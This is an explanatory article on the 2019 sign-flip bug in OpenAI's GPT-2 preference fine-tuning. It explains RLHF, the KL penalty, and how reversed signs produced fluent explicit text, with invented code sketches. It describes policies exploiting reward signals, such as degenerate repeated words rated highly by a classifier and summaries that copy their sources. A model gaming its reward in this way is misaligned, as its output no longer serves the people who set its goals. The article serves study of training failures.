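# The 2019 GPT-2 sign-flip bug in OpenAI's human preference fine-tuning

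## What was OpenAI training GPT-2 to do in 2019?

The GPT-2 sign-flip bug was a programming error at the AI company OpenAI in 2019. It reversed the reward in one training run, so a language model that should have learned to write cheerful prose instead learned to write what its trainers least wanted. The run was part of a research project on training language models from human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described the method and results that September. The six colleagues were Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, all then at OpenAI. The company published a shorter account for a wider public, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), on its blog on 19 September.

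GPT-2 is a language model. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by sampling one token after another from these probabilities. Training on a large body of text makes it good at producing plausible continuations, but these are often not what people want. OpenAI was trying to train it to produce continuations that people prefer.

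### Why learn a reward from people?

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called the reward for each attempt at a task, and changes so that high-reward attempts become more frequent. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For text, researchers had mostly used formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a machine's translation or summary shares with one that a person wrote. Ziegler and colleagues thought these formulas were poor substitutes for the real goal, and cited earlier work in which training on ROUGE alone had made summaries worse. They instead asked people which texts they preferred, trained a second network to predict the answers, and used its predictions as the reward.

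Christiano, Amodei and others had already done this in 2017 for simulated tasks such as Atari games. OpenAI moved to language for both safety and practical reasons. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on people and machines exchanging reasons in words. In one of these, debate, AI systems argue a question before a human judge. A learned reward for language would also let developers train for standards that no formula captures, such as OpenAI's example, "don't lie."

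Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on it, counts the 2019 paper as the first use of RLHF on language models in his talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). In *Lecture 1* of his course, he traces the method from that paper through a 2020 paper on summarization to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe was the basis for ChatGPT's. Lambert said in March 2026 that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are no longer the industry's main focus, and that more of the computing effort now goes into rewards that a program can check, such as those for correct answers in mathematics. Anthropic still lists RLHF among its training techniques in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, alongside reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

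### From labelers' choices to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues started from the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the style tasks, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction, by ordinary next-token prediction. They also lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely and so improves the average quality of its text. The resulting reference model, written ρ, stays fixed from then on. The rest of the procedure changes a copy of it called the policy, written π.

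OpenAI hired labelers through the data company Scale AI. A labeler read an excerpt and four continuations, then picked the best continuation according to written instructions and some examples that the researchers had labeled. Offering four options instead of two made better use of the time a labeler spent reading the excerpt. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which worked badly because even careful labelers used the scale differently, and scores drifted over a run as people got used to the policy's changing output.

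These choices were noisy. On the sentiment task, where random guesses would agree 25% of the time, two of the paper's authors picked the same continuation in 62% of cases, an author and a labeler in 44%, and two labelers in 38%. (These figures are from the appendix; the main text gives 38% for authors and labelers, which seems to be taken from the neighbouring row of the same table.) The choices carried some information about what the researchers had in mind, but any single answer was weak evidence.

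The reward model, written r, turns the choices into a score for any text. It starts as another copy of the reference model, with a fresh final layer that outputs a single number in place of token probabilities. Call the excerpt x and the four continuations y₀ to y₃. The scores imply a probability that a labeler will pick continuation b:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation has a 61% chance of being the labeler's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this rule. (The paper gives the logarithm of this expression as a "loss", which training minimizes, but omits the necessary minus sign. Neither of OpenAI's accounts connects this notation error with the bug.) The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers separately set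 the scale to give text from the reference model an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 2 therefore means that, by the reward model's estimate, a continuation is two standard deviations better than the untrained policy's typical output.

### The total reward

A policy that chased the reward model's score alone would soon find text that scores well and reads terribly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on a different quantity, the total reward R:

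$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The formula takes the reward model's score for the continuation and subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model. The fraction is the continuation's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to produce a certain sentence, the logarithm is about 0.69 and the reward falls by 0.69β. If it has become half as likely, the reward rises by the same amount. But the policy mostly produces sentences that have become more likely, and the logarithm's average over the policy's own output is never negative. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the subtracted term is the KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

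The KL penalty discouraged the policy from settling on a few stock phrases. It also kept the policy's text close to the kind of text labelers had judged, because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text were unreliable. On the style tasks, labelers judged the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic. They also trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of labelers. That policy produced meaningless strings of repeated words, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

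How hard the penalty bites depends on β. For a reward that is already known, Ziegler and colleagues write down the policy that would strike the ideal balance:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the probability of each continuation under the reference model by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one continuation scores 2 points more than another, its odds against the other improve by a factor of about 7 when β is 1, and by a factor of nearly 500 million when β is 0.1. With a large β, the policy therefore still writes much like the reference model, with a mild preference for high scores, while with a small β it will produce very unusual text if the score is high enough.

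On the style tasks the researchers did not pick β by hand. Runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target distance instead and let the program adjust β during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

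The first expression is the relative error, capped at 20% either way, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes this as a feedback controller. β grows when the policy has moved too far, which pulls it back, and shrinks when the policy has stayed too close, which lets it move further.

OpenAI trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that limits how much any one update can change the policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty limits that total. In each episode, the policy was given an excerpt, generated a continuation and received a total reward. A run lasted 2 million episodes. On the style tasks, these were split into batches of 1,024, making a little under 2,000 batches in all.

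### Online and offline data collection

There are two ways to collect labels for the reward model. In offline data collection, labelers judge only text from the reference model, before the policy's training begins, and the reward model then stays fixed. This is simple to run, but the policy moves away from the reference model as it learns, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything the labelers saw.

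Online data collection addresses this by having labelers judge the current policy's output while training continues. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during training, each time afresh on all the labels gathered so far. They requested labels faster early on, aiming to collect three quarters of the labels that remained at the start by halfway through the episodes. If the labelers fell behind schedule, the policy's training paused until they caught up. OpenAI said it usually took about 30 minutes to get a label back after generating a text.

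The online system had to run labeling, reward model training and policy training together, and a fault in any of them could break the whole system. The researchers found online training worth the added difficulty for summarization but unnecessary for style. As a compromise, they planned to collect labels in large batches in later work and freeze the reward model between batches.

### The sentiment task

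In the simplest task, which is also the most relevant to the bug, the policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a BookCorpus novel, a few sentences at most, and wrote 24 more tokens. Labelers had to choose "the most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood the events implied. They also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative.

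The researchers wanted labelers to see text that read like a complete thought, so they showed them only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the text off at that period. During training, a continuation without such a period received a fixed reward of −1.

In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model had one of them ask to speak to the police officer. The trained model wrote that the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them". The other samples are similar. People smile and compliment each other, and their eyes twinkle.

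For this task, Ziegler and colleagues set the target distance at 10 nats, an average of roughly 0.4 nats per token over 24 tokens. At that distance, the policy typically made each token it wrote about one and a half times as probable as the reference model did, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over a whole continuation. The policy could therefore change what happened in the story a good deal, as long as each word still followed fairly naturally from the last.

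The three other tasks were continuing BookCorpus excerpts in vividly descriptive language, summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit, and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

### What the training achieved

The method worked for style, with relatively few labels. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the tuned model's continuations were preferred to the untuned model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for sentiment, but its results table and the blog post both give 88%.) Each evaluation used 1,024 excerpts and took the majority vote of three labelers. Using four times as many labels brought no clear gain, and labelers preferred the offline and online versions of the sentiment model equally often. The model trained on human choices also beat the one from the trial run with the Amazon review classifier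 in 77% of contexts. This is some evidence that the labelers' judgments contained more than a crude measure of positive words.

The judges behind these percentages came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the model. A high score therefore shows that the policy learned what those labelers pick, but not whether they pick what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged this limit and called this way of evaluating "perilous".

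The summarization models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, skipping greetings and other preamble. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained nothing that the source did not support, compared with 6 out of 30 on each for the untuned model. Labelers preferred the copied summaries even to those written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news.

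The researchers disagreed with that preference. They found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and OpenAI suspected that labelers in a hurry had taken the shortcut of selecting summaries that copied.

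## What exactly did OpenAI disclose, and what did it leave out?

Almost everything known about the bug comes from one seven-sentence paragraph of about 140 words. Ziegler and colleagues put it near the end of their paper, under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior", as the last of four difficulties they met in the project. OpenAI's blog post has nearly the same paragraph, but the same eight people wrote both, so the post isn't independent confirmation of the paper's account.

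### The paragraph, claim by claim

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* says that a bug introduced in one of OpenAI's "code refactors" reversed the sign of the reward. Refactoring is meant to make code cleaner or easier to extend without changing what it does. On this account, the error came from maintenance work on a program that had presumably rewarded the right thing until then, not from a misjudgment about what to reward.

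"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" doesn't specify whether "the reward" that the bug flipped was the reward model's score, r, or the total reward, R, which already includes the KL penalty. The paper says that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". It also says the model was "still regularizing towards natural language", so the penalty must have ended up pulling in its usual direction, but the paper doesn't explain how.

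OpenAI reported that the model optimized for negative sentiment and "quickly learned to output only content of this form", meaning sexually explicit text, because the instructions had told labelers to give such text very low ratings. OpenAI is very unlikely to have been wrong that the output was explicit, since reading a few dozen samples would show it. But it gave no figures to support "only" or "quickly", omitting both the share of samples that were explicit and the number of episodes the change took. Its explanation is a plausible inference, but it reported no run that would test it, such as one with the same reversed reward and no rule about explicit text.

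"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. "Maximally" is best read loosely, since the paper gives no scores from the reward model. The instructions also told labelers to treat "otherwise offensive content" the same as explicit text, so by that standard explicit text was one of several kinds of worst output.

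In the last two sentences, the authors report that they were asleep during training and that the problem "was noticed only once training had finished". They suggest that a mechanism like the Andon cord, which any worker at a Toyota plant can pull to signal a fault and have the line stopped, could have prevented this by letting any labeler halt the run.

### Where the two versions differ

The paper uses the phrase "still regularizing towards natural language" where the blog post uses "preserving natural language". In machine learning, regularizing a model means pulling it towards something during training, in this case the reference model. The paper's wording therefore describes what the KL penalty was doing, while the blog post's describes how the output read. The two are compatible, but only the paper's wording helps a reader work out the mechanism.

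The other difference is that only in the paper did OpenAI say the model wrote explicit text "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The starting point is presumably the excerpt that the model had to continue. This detail matters because the excerpts came from novels, and a reader of the blog post alone could suppose that the model wrote explicit text only where the story was already heading that way.

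### What neither version contains

The paper includes no sample outputs from the run with the reversed reward, although its appendix has samples from all four tasks and even the meaningless strings from the policy that OpenAI trained without a KL penalty. OpenAI may have left them out for decency, but it doesn't give a reason. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the text was fluent, and can't judge how fluent or varied it was.

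OpenAI's two accounts also don't show the faulty line of code or explain what the refactor was for. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* by Jai and Writer (2024), the script for a Rational Animations YouTube video about the episode, says that OpenAI "has never revealed the exact details". The scriptwriters think it "plausible" that someone deleted a minus sign, but this is a guess. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a minus sign or an individual programmer.

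The public code doesn't show exactly what the bug was. The repository that accompanies the paper, *lm-human-preferences*, is an archive that OpenAI provides as is, with no updates expected. It is a reduced release of the researchers' system that covers only offline data collection and works only with a smaller, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The public version presumably has the corrected sign, since the paper's sentiment results came out the right way round. Neither account links the bug to a particular file, and nobody appears to have traced it to one.

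The researchers also don't describe how they fixed the bug. They must have trained the published sentiment model with the correct sign, because it wrote about people who smile at each other. But they don't say whether they added a test to catch a reversed reward or an alarm to wake someone up.

Ziegler and colleagues don't give the run's date, length or model size. It took place before the paper and the blog post came out in September 2019. They slept through it, which suggests that it took no more than a night, although it may have started before they went to bed. The main experiments with human labels used the 774-million-parameter model, so that is the most likely size. But the researchers also used the 124-million-parameter model for some experiments with the automatic sentiment classifier, and they don't say which model the bug affected.

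OpenAI also says that the problem "was noticed" without saying who noticed it or how. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say they routinely judged their models' output themselves because they could trust one another to do the task honestly. One of them may therefore have found the problem by reading the new samples in the morning. A complaint from Scale AI could also have alerted them. Late discovery was not unusual in this project, since OpenAI reports that drops in label quality often went undetected until a run had ended.

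No fuller account seems to have appeared since from any of the eight authors, Scale AI, or the labelers. There is no sign that OpenAI released the faulty model. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the company published fine-tuned versions of the smaller model and some of the labels from the main experiments. The training changed only a copy of GPT-2, though popular titles such as the video's can give the impression that GPT-2 itself went wrong.

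### Which task was it?

Some of the missing facts can be inferred, with varying confidence. The task was almost certainly sentiment. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says the model optimized for "negative sentiment", which is what a reversed reward for happy continuations would produce. The labelers' instructions also suggest this. The paper's appendix has four sets of instructions, for sentiment, vivid description and two kinds of summary, and only the sentiment set mentions sexually explicit text. It told labelers not to choose such text "even if it expresses a positive attitude".

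The sentiment experiments with the Amazon review classifier don't fit the description of the bug, because "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributes the explicit text to OpenAI's instructions to human labelers.

### Were labelers at work during the run?

Labelers were probably reading the policy's output while it trained, which would make this a run with online data collection. The evidence is the remark about an Andon cord, which would let labelers stop training. In an offline run, they would already have finished their work, so they would have had nothing to object to and no run to stop.

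That argument is weaker if offline runs included progress checks, because labelers could then have seen the explicit text in those runs too. In these checks, labelers compared two continuations from the current policy with two from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues describe the checks in their section on online data collection, but don't make clear whether offline runs had them.

The project's history still makes an online run more likely. The researchers at first believed that online collection would be crucial, and they arranged for Scale AI to return labels quickly. They used this fast service even for the offline experiments.

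The labeling for a sentiment run could also have been finished in one night. The online system kept at least 1,000 requests open with the labelers at any moment, and the usual wait was half an hour, which works out at roughly 2,000 labels an hour. At that rate, a run with 5,000 labels, the number behind the main sentiment results, would need about two and a half hours of labeling, while a summarization run with 60,000 labels would need about 30 hours. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" doesn't give the computing time for the policy's 2 million episodes, which may well have taken longer than the labeling.

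### Did the labelers rate or choose?

It is hard to tell which labeling scheme was in use when the bug occurred. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says labelers were told to give explicit text "very low ratings". In the scheme behind the published results, labelers only chose the best sample and couldn't rate any text low. The phrase fits the earlier 1-to-10 scheme much better. If the bug occurred under that scheme, the run took place early in the project, and the labelers were probably following instructions that OpenAI never published.

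The earlier rating scheme would also be consistent with an online run. Its scores drifted, which could only happen if labelers kept seeing new output from the policy, so at least some early runs combined ratings with online collection.

But "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" uses "rate" loosely elsewhere. It says that three humans "rated" each of the final evaluations, which were choices among four continuations. It also describes online collection in general as humans who "continuously rate" the policy's output. "Very low ratings" may simply mean that labelers were never to pick explicit text. The wording suggests the older scheme, but it is too little evidence to be sure.

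The answer affects how far the paper's technical details apply to the faulty run. The paper's reward model formula is for a choice among four texts, and a model trained on scores from 1 to 10 would need a different formula. Other settings, such as the target distance of 10 nats for the sentiment task, also come from the finished experiments, and the researchers may have chosen them after the faulty run. The sign error doesn't depend on these details, because both rating schemes produce a single score whose sign the program can flip.

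## How could a reversed reward produce fluent text instead of gibberish?

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the text stayed fluent because the bug reversed the KL penalty along with the reward. That explanation works if "the reward" means the total reward, R, but not if it means the reward model's score, r, because reversing the penalty would then encourage gibberish.

### Two meanings of "the reward"

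Averaged over the policy's own text, the total reward is r − βKL, where KL is the policy's distance from the reference model. If a bug reverses only the score r, the policy maximizes −r − βKL. Training moves it towards text that labelers disliked, but the penalty still keeps it close to the reference model, so it should write fluent, unpleasant prose. If the bug also reverses the penalty, the policy maximizes −r + βKL. This rewards moving away from the reference model, which should lead to gibberish. OpenAI reported the opposite, that reversing the reward usually produces gibberish but reversing both produced fluent text.

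Now suppose the bug reverses the total reward. Negating r − βKL gives −r + βKL, so the penalty becomes a bonus and the text should fall apart, just as OpenAI says it usually would. But if the bug has also reversed the penalty inside R, the quantity being negated is r + βKL:

$$-(r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) = -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The penalty has changed sign twice, so it is a penalty again, while the score has changed sign only once. This matches the result OpenAI described.

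Reversing the score alone would also give the final formula, −r − βKL, so it's possible that only the score changed sign and OpenAI described the mechanism loosely. Either way, the policy was trained toward the same goal.

### The four combinations of signs

A toy example shows what each combination of signs favors. Suppose only three continuations exist for the excerpt about the police station:

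- The constable smiles at the visitors. The reference model writes this almost half the time, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.
- The constable insults the visitors. The reference model also writes this almost half the time, and the score is −1.
- The continuation is a string of random words. Its probability under the reference model is one in a billion, and the score is 0.

Let β be 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), in which the software company Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's public code. The table gives the total a policy would receive on average if it always wrote the same continuation.

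| What the bug reverses | What the policy maximizes | Smile | Insult | Random words | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βKL | 0.90 | −1.10 | −3.11 | Fluent, happy text |
| The total reward R | −r + βKL | −0.90 | 1.10 | 3.11 | Gibberish |
| The KL penalty alone | r + βKL | 1.10 | −0.90 | 3.11 | Gibberish |
| Both R and the penalty inside it | −r − βKL | −1.10 | 0.90 | −3.11 | Fluent, bad text |

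When drifting earns a bonus, the random words get the highest reward whether or not the score is reversed. Reversing R alone creates that bonus, so although the insult beats the smile by 2 points, the random words beat both because they are so improbable. The insult ranks first only when the score is reversed and drifting is still penalized.

### Why a bonus for drift leads to gibberish

The pull towards nonsense is much stronger in a real language model. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are 50,257²⁴ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and the least likely has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257²⁴. A policy that always wrote that continuation would be at least 260 nats from the reference model, compared with OpenAI's target of 10 nats for the sentiment task. At a β of 0.15, 260 nats would add a bonus of 39 points. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation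 of 1 on the reference model's text, so the bonus would outweigh any ordinary difference in mood.

A best policy still exists, because the number of possible continuations is finite. It would answer each excerpt with a single, extremely improbable string. Varying its answers wouldn't help, since a mixture of strings is never farther from the reference model than the individual strings are on average. Training would be unlikely to find the exact string, because PPO learns only from text that the policy samples. PPO would instead reinforce whatever unlikely tokens came up, and the text would become less and less like English.

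This drift would need something to start it. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the logarithm in the KL term is at first zero for every continuation, and there is no bonus. The score would first move the policy away from the reference model, and the bonus would then reward it for moving farther.

Lambert derives a result that makes it clearer why reversing R doesn't simply turn good writing into bad writing. Maximizing the total reward is the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from the ideal policy, π_opt, which is proportional to ρ·exp(r/β):

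$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \text{constant} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{opt}})$$

Training on R moves the policy towards π_opt, so training on −R must move it as far from π_opt as possible. Under −R, the policy OpenAI wanted is the worst possible one. Random words are farther from happy prose than insulting prose is. In the toy example, a policy that always writes the insult is about 13 nats from π_opt, and one that always writes the random words is about 27 nats away.

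### What text looks like without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues didn't publish any text from a model trained with a bonus for drifting from the reference model. The closest examples they published are from a policy trained with the Amazon review classifier and no KL penalty, responding to three different excerpts from novels. The reference model continues each excerpt in more or less ordinary English. The policy trained without a penalty gives the same reply to all three, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

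The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The replies became more varied, with the names Liam and Chloe appearing among strings of adverbs, but they still made no sense because the bonus, unlike the penalty, didn't keep the policy close to ordinary English.

These runs removed the penalty instead of reversing it, so the policy was not rewarded for staying near normal English or for leaving it. It moved toward whatever text the classifier scored highest, and some positive words survived, as in "Love this ride". A reversed penalty would also reward each improbable word, which could remove even this connection to sentiment, so the samples probably understate its effect.

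Training without a KL penalty doesn't always ruin a model's text. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with the open language model OLMo-2-7B in which β was zero and the reward came from a program that could check the answers. The reward rose steadily while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. Several 2026 training recipes, including those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also have no KL penalty. Lambert says checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. The 2019 sentiment experiments used scores from neural networks, so they needed the penalty more.

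### Why reversing both signs kept the text fluent

With both signs reversed, the best policy has nearly the same form as the one OpenAI wanted:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The only change is the minus sign in the exponent, which makes low-scoring continuations more likely. The formula still multiplies by ρ, so a continuation that is very unlikely under the reference model stays unlikely unless its score is very low. At a β of 0.15, a string a billion times less likely than an ordinary insult would have to score about 3.1 points lower to become equally common. Overcoming a much larger gap in likelihood would require an exceptionally low score.

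In the toy example, the intended policy is about 600,000 times as likely to produce the smile as the insult. Reversing both signs makes the insult more likely by the same factor. Random words are extremely rare under both policies.

The penalty also helped keep the text readable enough to recognize as bad. Without it, the policy could have found meaningless strings with very low scores just as easily as meaningless strings with high scores turned up in the classifier experiment.

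Training doesn't necessarily reach the optimum this formula describes. In the classifier experiments, where the true reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best reward possible at each distance from the reference model. After 2 million episodes, their policies still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. The faulty policy probably wasn't the worst its reversed reward allowed, either. In the same experiments, policies could get higher rewards by moving farther from the reference model, but their text became less natural. Fluency therefore depended on the strength of the penalty as well as its sign.

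A rule about periods could have worked against fluency even with the KL penalty's sign correct. In the finished sentiment experiments, a continuation without a period in the right place received a fixed score of −1. Hugging Face explains that the public code substitutes this value for the reward model's score. If the faulty run had the same rule and the bug negated the score after the substitution, an unfinished sentence would have earned +1. Training would then have favored unfinished sentences, unless the policy found complete ones that scored below −1 before the negation. Explicit text probably did score that low, given the labelers' instructions. If the bug reversed only the reward model's output before the substitution, the −1 would have remained a penalty. Samples from the run might show which happened.

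### How one mistake could reverse both signs

One bug could easily have reversed both signs if two parts of the program shared a piece of code.

Hugging Face's guide describes how the public code calculates the total reward. For each token, the code subtracts the log probability under the reference model from the log probability under the policy, then multiplies the difference by β to get that token's share of the KL penalty. It adds the reward model's score only at the last token. Hugging Face ran OpenAI's original code alongside its own version and got nearly identical learning curves on the style tasks, which is good evidence that the released code has the correct signs.

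The calculation contains two subtractions. One compares the policy with the reference model, and the other takes the penalty away from the score. Suppose an earlier version of the program had used a shared function for both, and a refactor swapped the order of the two numbers inside it:

```python
def difference(a, b):
    return b - a          # should be a - b

kl = difference(logp_policy, logp_reference)
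# kl now has the wrong sign

total = difference(score, beta * kl)
# total is now -score - beta * (the true kl)
```

Swapping the order once, inside the shared function, reverses both subtractions and gives −r − βKL.

A lost minus sign could have the same effect. Training minimizes a loss, so a program that is meant to maximize a reward has to put a minus sign in front of it. An older version of the PPO trainer from TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, survives in a user's repository on Hugging Face. It has a minus sign in front of β where it calculates the penalty. It has another in the loss, in front of the advantage, which measures how much better an outcome was than the program had predicted. Suppose a program used one shared function to supply both minus signs:

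```python
def negative(x):
    return x              # should be -x

total = score + negative(beta * kl)
# total is now score + beta * kl

loss = negative(total)
# the program now minimizes the total
```

Minimizing r + βKL is the same as maximizing −r − βKL, so this mistake also ends in fluent, bad text. (The second example leaves out the step from total reward to advantage, which wouldn't change the result.)

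Both programs are invented examples. In the TRL trainer, the two minus signs are on separate lines with no shared function, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown that OpenAI's 2019 code had such a function. Later steps in the public code wouldn't have corrected the mistake. According to Hugging Face, the program rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before it updates the policy. This changes their size but wouldn't restore the direction the researchers intended.

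Jai and Writer proposed a similar explanation in their 2024 script for Rational Animations. In their version, the faulty code affects both the part of the training that encourages coherent text and the part that combines coherence with the labelers' preferences. The coherence signal flips twice, so it is unchanged, while the preference signal flips only once. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this or any other reconstruction.

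TRL's later history shows how a routine change can move one of these minus signs. The older trainer stores the penalty as a negative number called "non_score_reward" and adds it to the score. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a later version in which this number is positive and the program subtracts it. An early report on TRL, published on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases, also describes it as a positive number to subtract. Both versions are correct, but a programmer who switched from one to the other and updated only one of the two lines would turn the penalty into a bonus. That mistake would reverse only the penalty, so by itself it would produce gibberish.

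Hugging Face's guide makes this sign error in its explanation. It says that the program multiplies the difference in log probabilities by β and adds the result to the score, when the result should be subtracted. In its example, a three-token continuation has a score of 0.4 and the log-probability differences add up to 0.261. With a β of 0.15, the correct total is about 0.36. Following the guide's wording gives about 0.44, which rewards drift. The error seems to be only in the text, since the learning curves show that Hugging Face's code reproduced OpenAI's results.

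Equation 1 in the 2019 paper, which gives the reward model's loss, is missing a minus sign, but that isn't evidence about the bug. A program that followed the printed formula would train the reward model to prefer what labelers rejected. It wouldn't reverse the KL penalty, which the bug also did.

### What the automatic adjustment of β would have done

The machine-learning library PyTorch now includes a version of the controller that adjusted β on the style tasks. The controller raises β when the policy is past its target distance and lowers β when the policy is short of it. This works only if a larger β pulls the policy back.

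If R and the penalty inside it both have the wrong sign, a larger β still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. As long as the program measures the divergence correctly, the controller should behave as it would in a run without the bug, and the policy should settle near the target divergence, though it would have moved away from the reference model in the wrong direction. Lambert says that people who train models watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, but in this run the curve could have looked normal.

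If the policy earns a bonus for drifting from the reference model, the controller eventually increases the drift. At first drift is below its target, so the controller lowers β and the bonus shrinks. The score still pushes the policy away from the reference model, and once drift passes the target, the controller raises β. The larger bonus causes more drift, so the controller raises β again. With the published settings, β could grow by 2% per batch, doubling every 35 batches. A run of just under 2,000 batches is long enough for more than 50 doublings, after which the score would have little effect. This applies whether the bug reverses R or only the penalty.

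The two invented programs begin with the same total reward but differ at this point. In the program with the lost minus sign, the KL divergence is correct and only its use in the reward is wrong, so the controller would receive the right number and could keep the policy near its target. In the program with the swapped subtraction, the divergence comes out negative. If the controller received that number, it would respond at every step as if the policy were too close to the reference model, lowering β by 2% per batch. After 500 batches, about a quarter of the run, β would be less than one ten-thousandth of its starting value. The policy would then be training on the reversed score with practically no penalty, much like the classifier run that ended in gibberish.

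Hugging Face's older TRL trainer passes the controller the same KL values that it uses for the penalty. It also prints a warning if their average falls below −1, since a negative average can be an early sign of failed training. If OpenAI's code worked the same way, the swapped subtraction would be hard to reconcile with fluent text unless β was fixed. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β in some experiments and adjusted it in others, and they don't say which they did in the faulty run. If β did change automatically, the fluent text suggests that the program still measured the policy's distance correctly and that the sign went wrong later in the calculation.

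Online data collection weakens this inference. If labelers were judging the policy's output as it changed, they would have preferred harmless nonsense to explicit text, and the retrained reward model would have learned to score the nonsense higher. The reversed score would then have discouraged the policy from producing nonsense. New labels could have kept the text explicit after the penalty had faded, but they would have done little to keep it grammatical, because a jumble of obscene words could still have received the lowest score.

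## Why did the model write sexually explicit text and not merely sad text?

A reversed reward for happy text sounds like a reward for sad text. But under the labelers' instructions, sad text wasn't the worst kind.

### The rule about explicit content

Labelers looking for the happiest continuation had to reject sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text even if its attitude was positive. This suggests the researchers expected some explicit text to be cheerful, as love scenes in novels often are. The rule put such scenes at the bottom of the ranking, below sad text, so the reversed reward steered the policy toward them. Without the rule, labelers might have picked them as the happiest option, and the reversed reward would have steered the policy away from them.

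The instructions for the descriptiveness task had no such rule. Labelers judged how many physical details a continuation contained and how vivid they were, and ignored abstract facts. Reversing the reward on that task would presumably have produced vague, abstract prose. A love scene is full of physical detail, so the policy might have been very unlikely to write one.

The labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues had labeled. The researchers warn that the written instructions therefore don't completely define the task, and they don't say whether any of the 50 comparisons contained explicit text.

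### How picking the best text teaches a model what is worst

If labelers just picked the best of four texts, the reward model could learn how bad explicit text was only from how rarely they chose it.

The formula for the labeler's choice shows how this works. For a comparison in which the labeler picked continuation b, training pushes the score of each continuation i in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log P(b)}{\partial r_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=b] - P(i)$$

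The first term on the right is 1 for the chosen continuation and 0 for the others. The chosen text's score therefore goes up, and each rejected text's score goes down in proportion to the reward model's predicted chance that it would be chosen. If all four scores start out equal, each rejected text gets a downward push of 0.25. The push shrinks as the score falls but never reaches zero, so the score of a text that is never chosen keeps falling, more and more slowly. A text 4 points below three equally scored alternatives has a predicted chance of 0.6%, so another rejection pushes its score down about one-fortieth as much as the first did.

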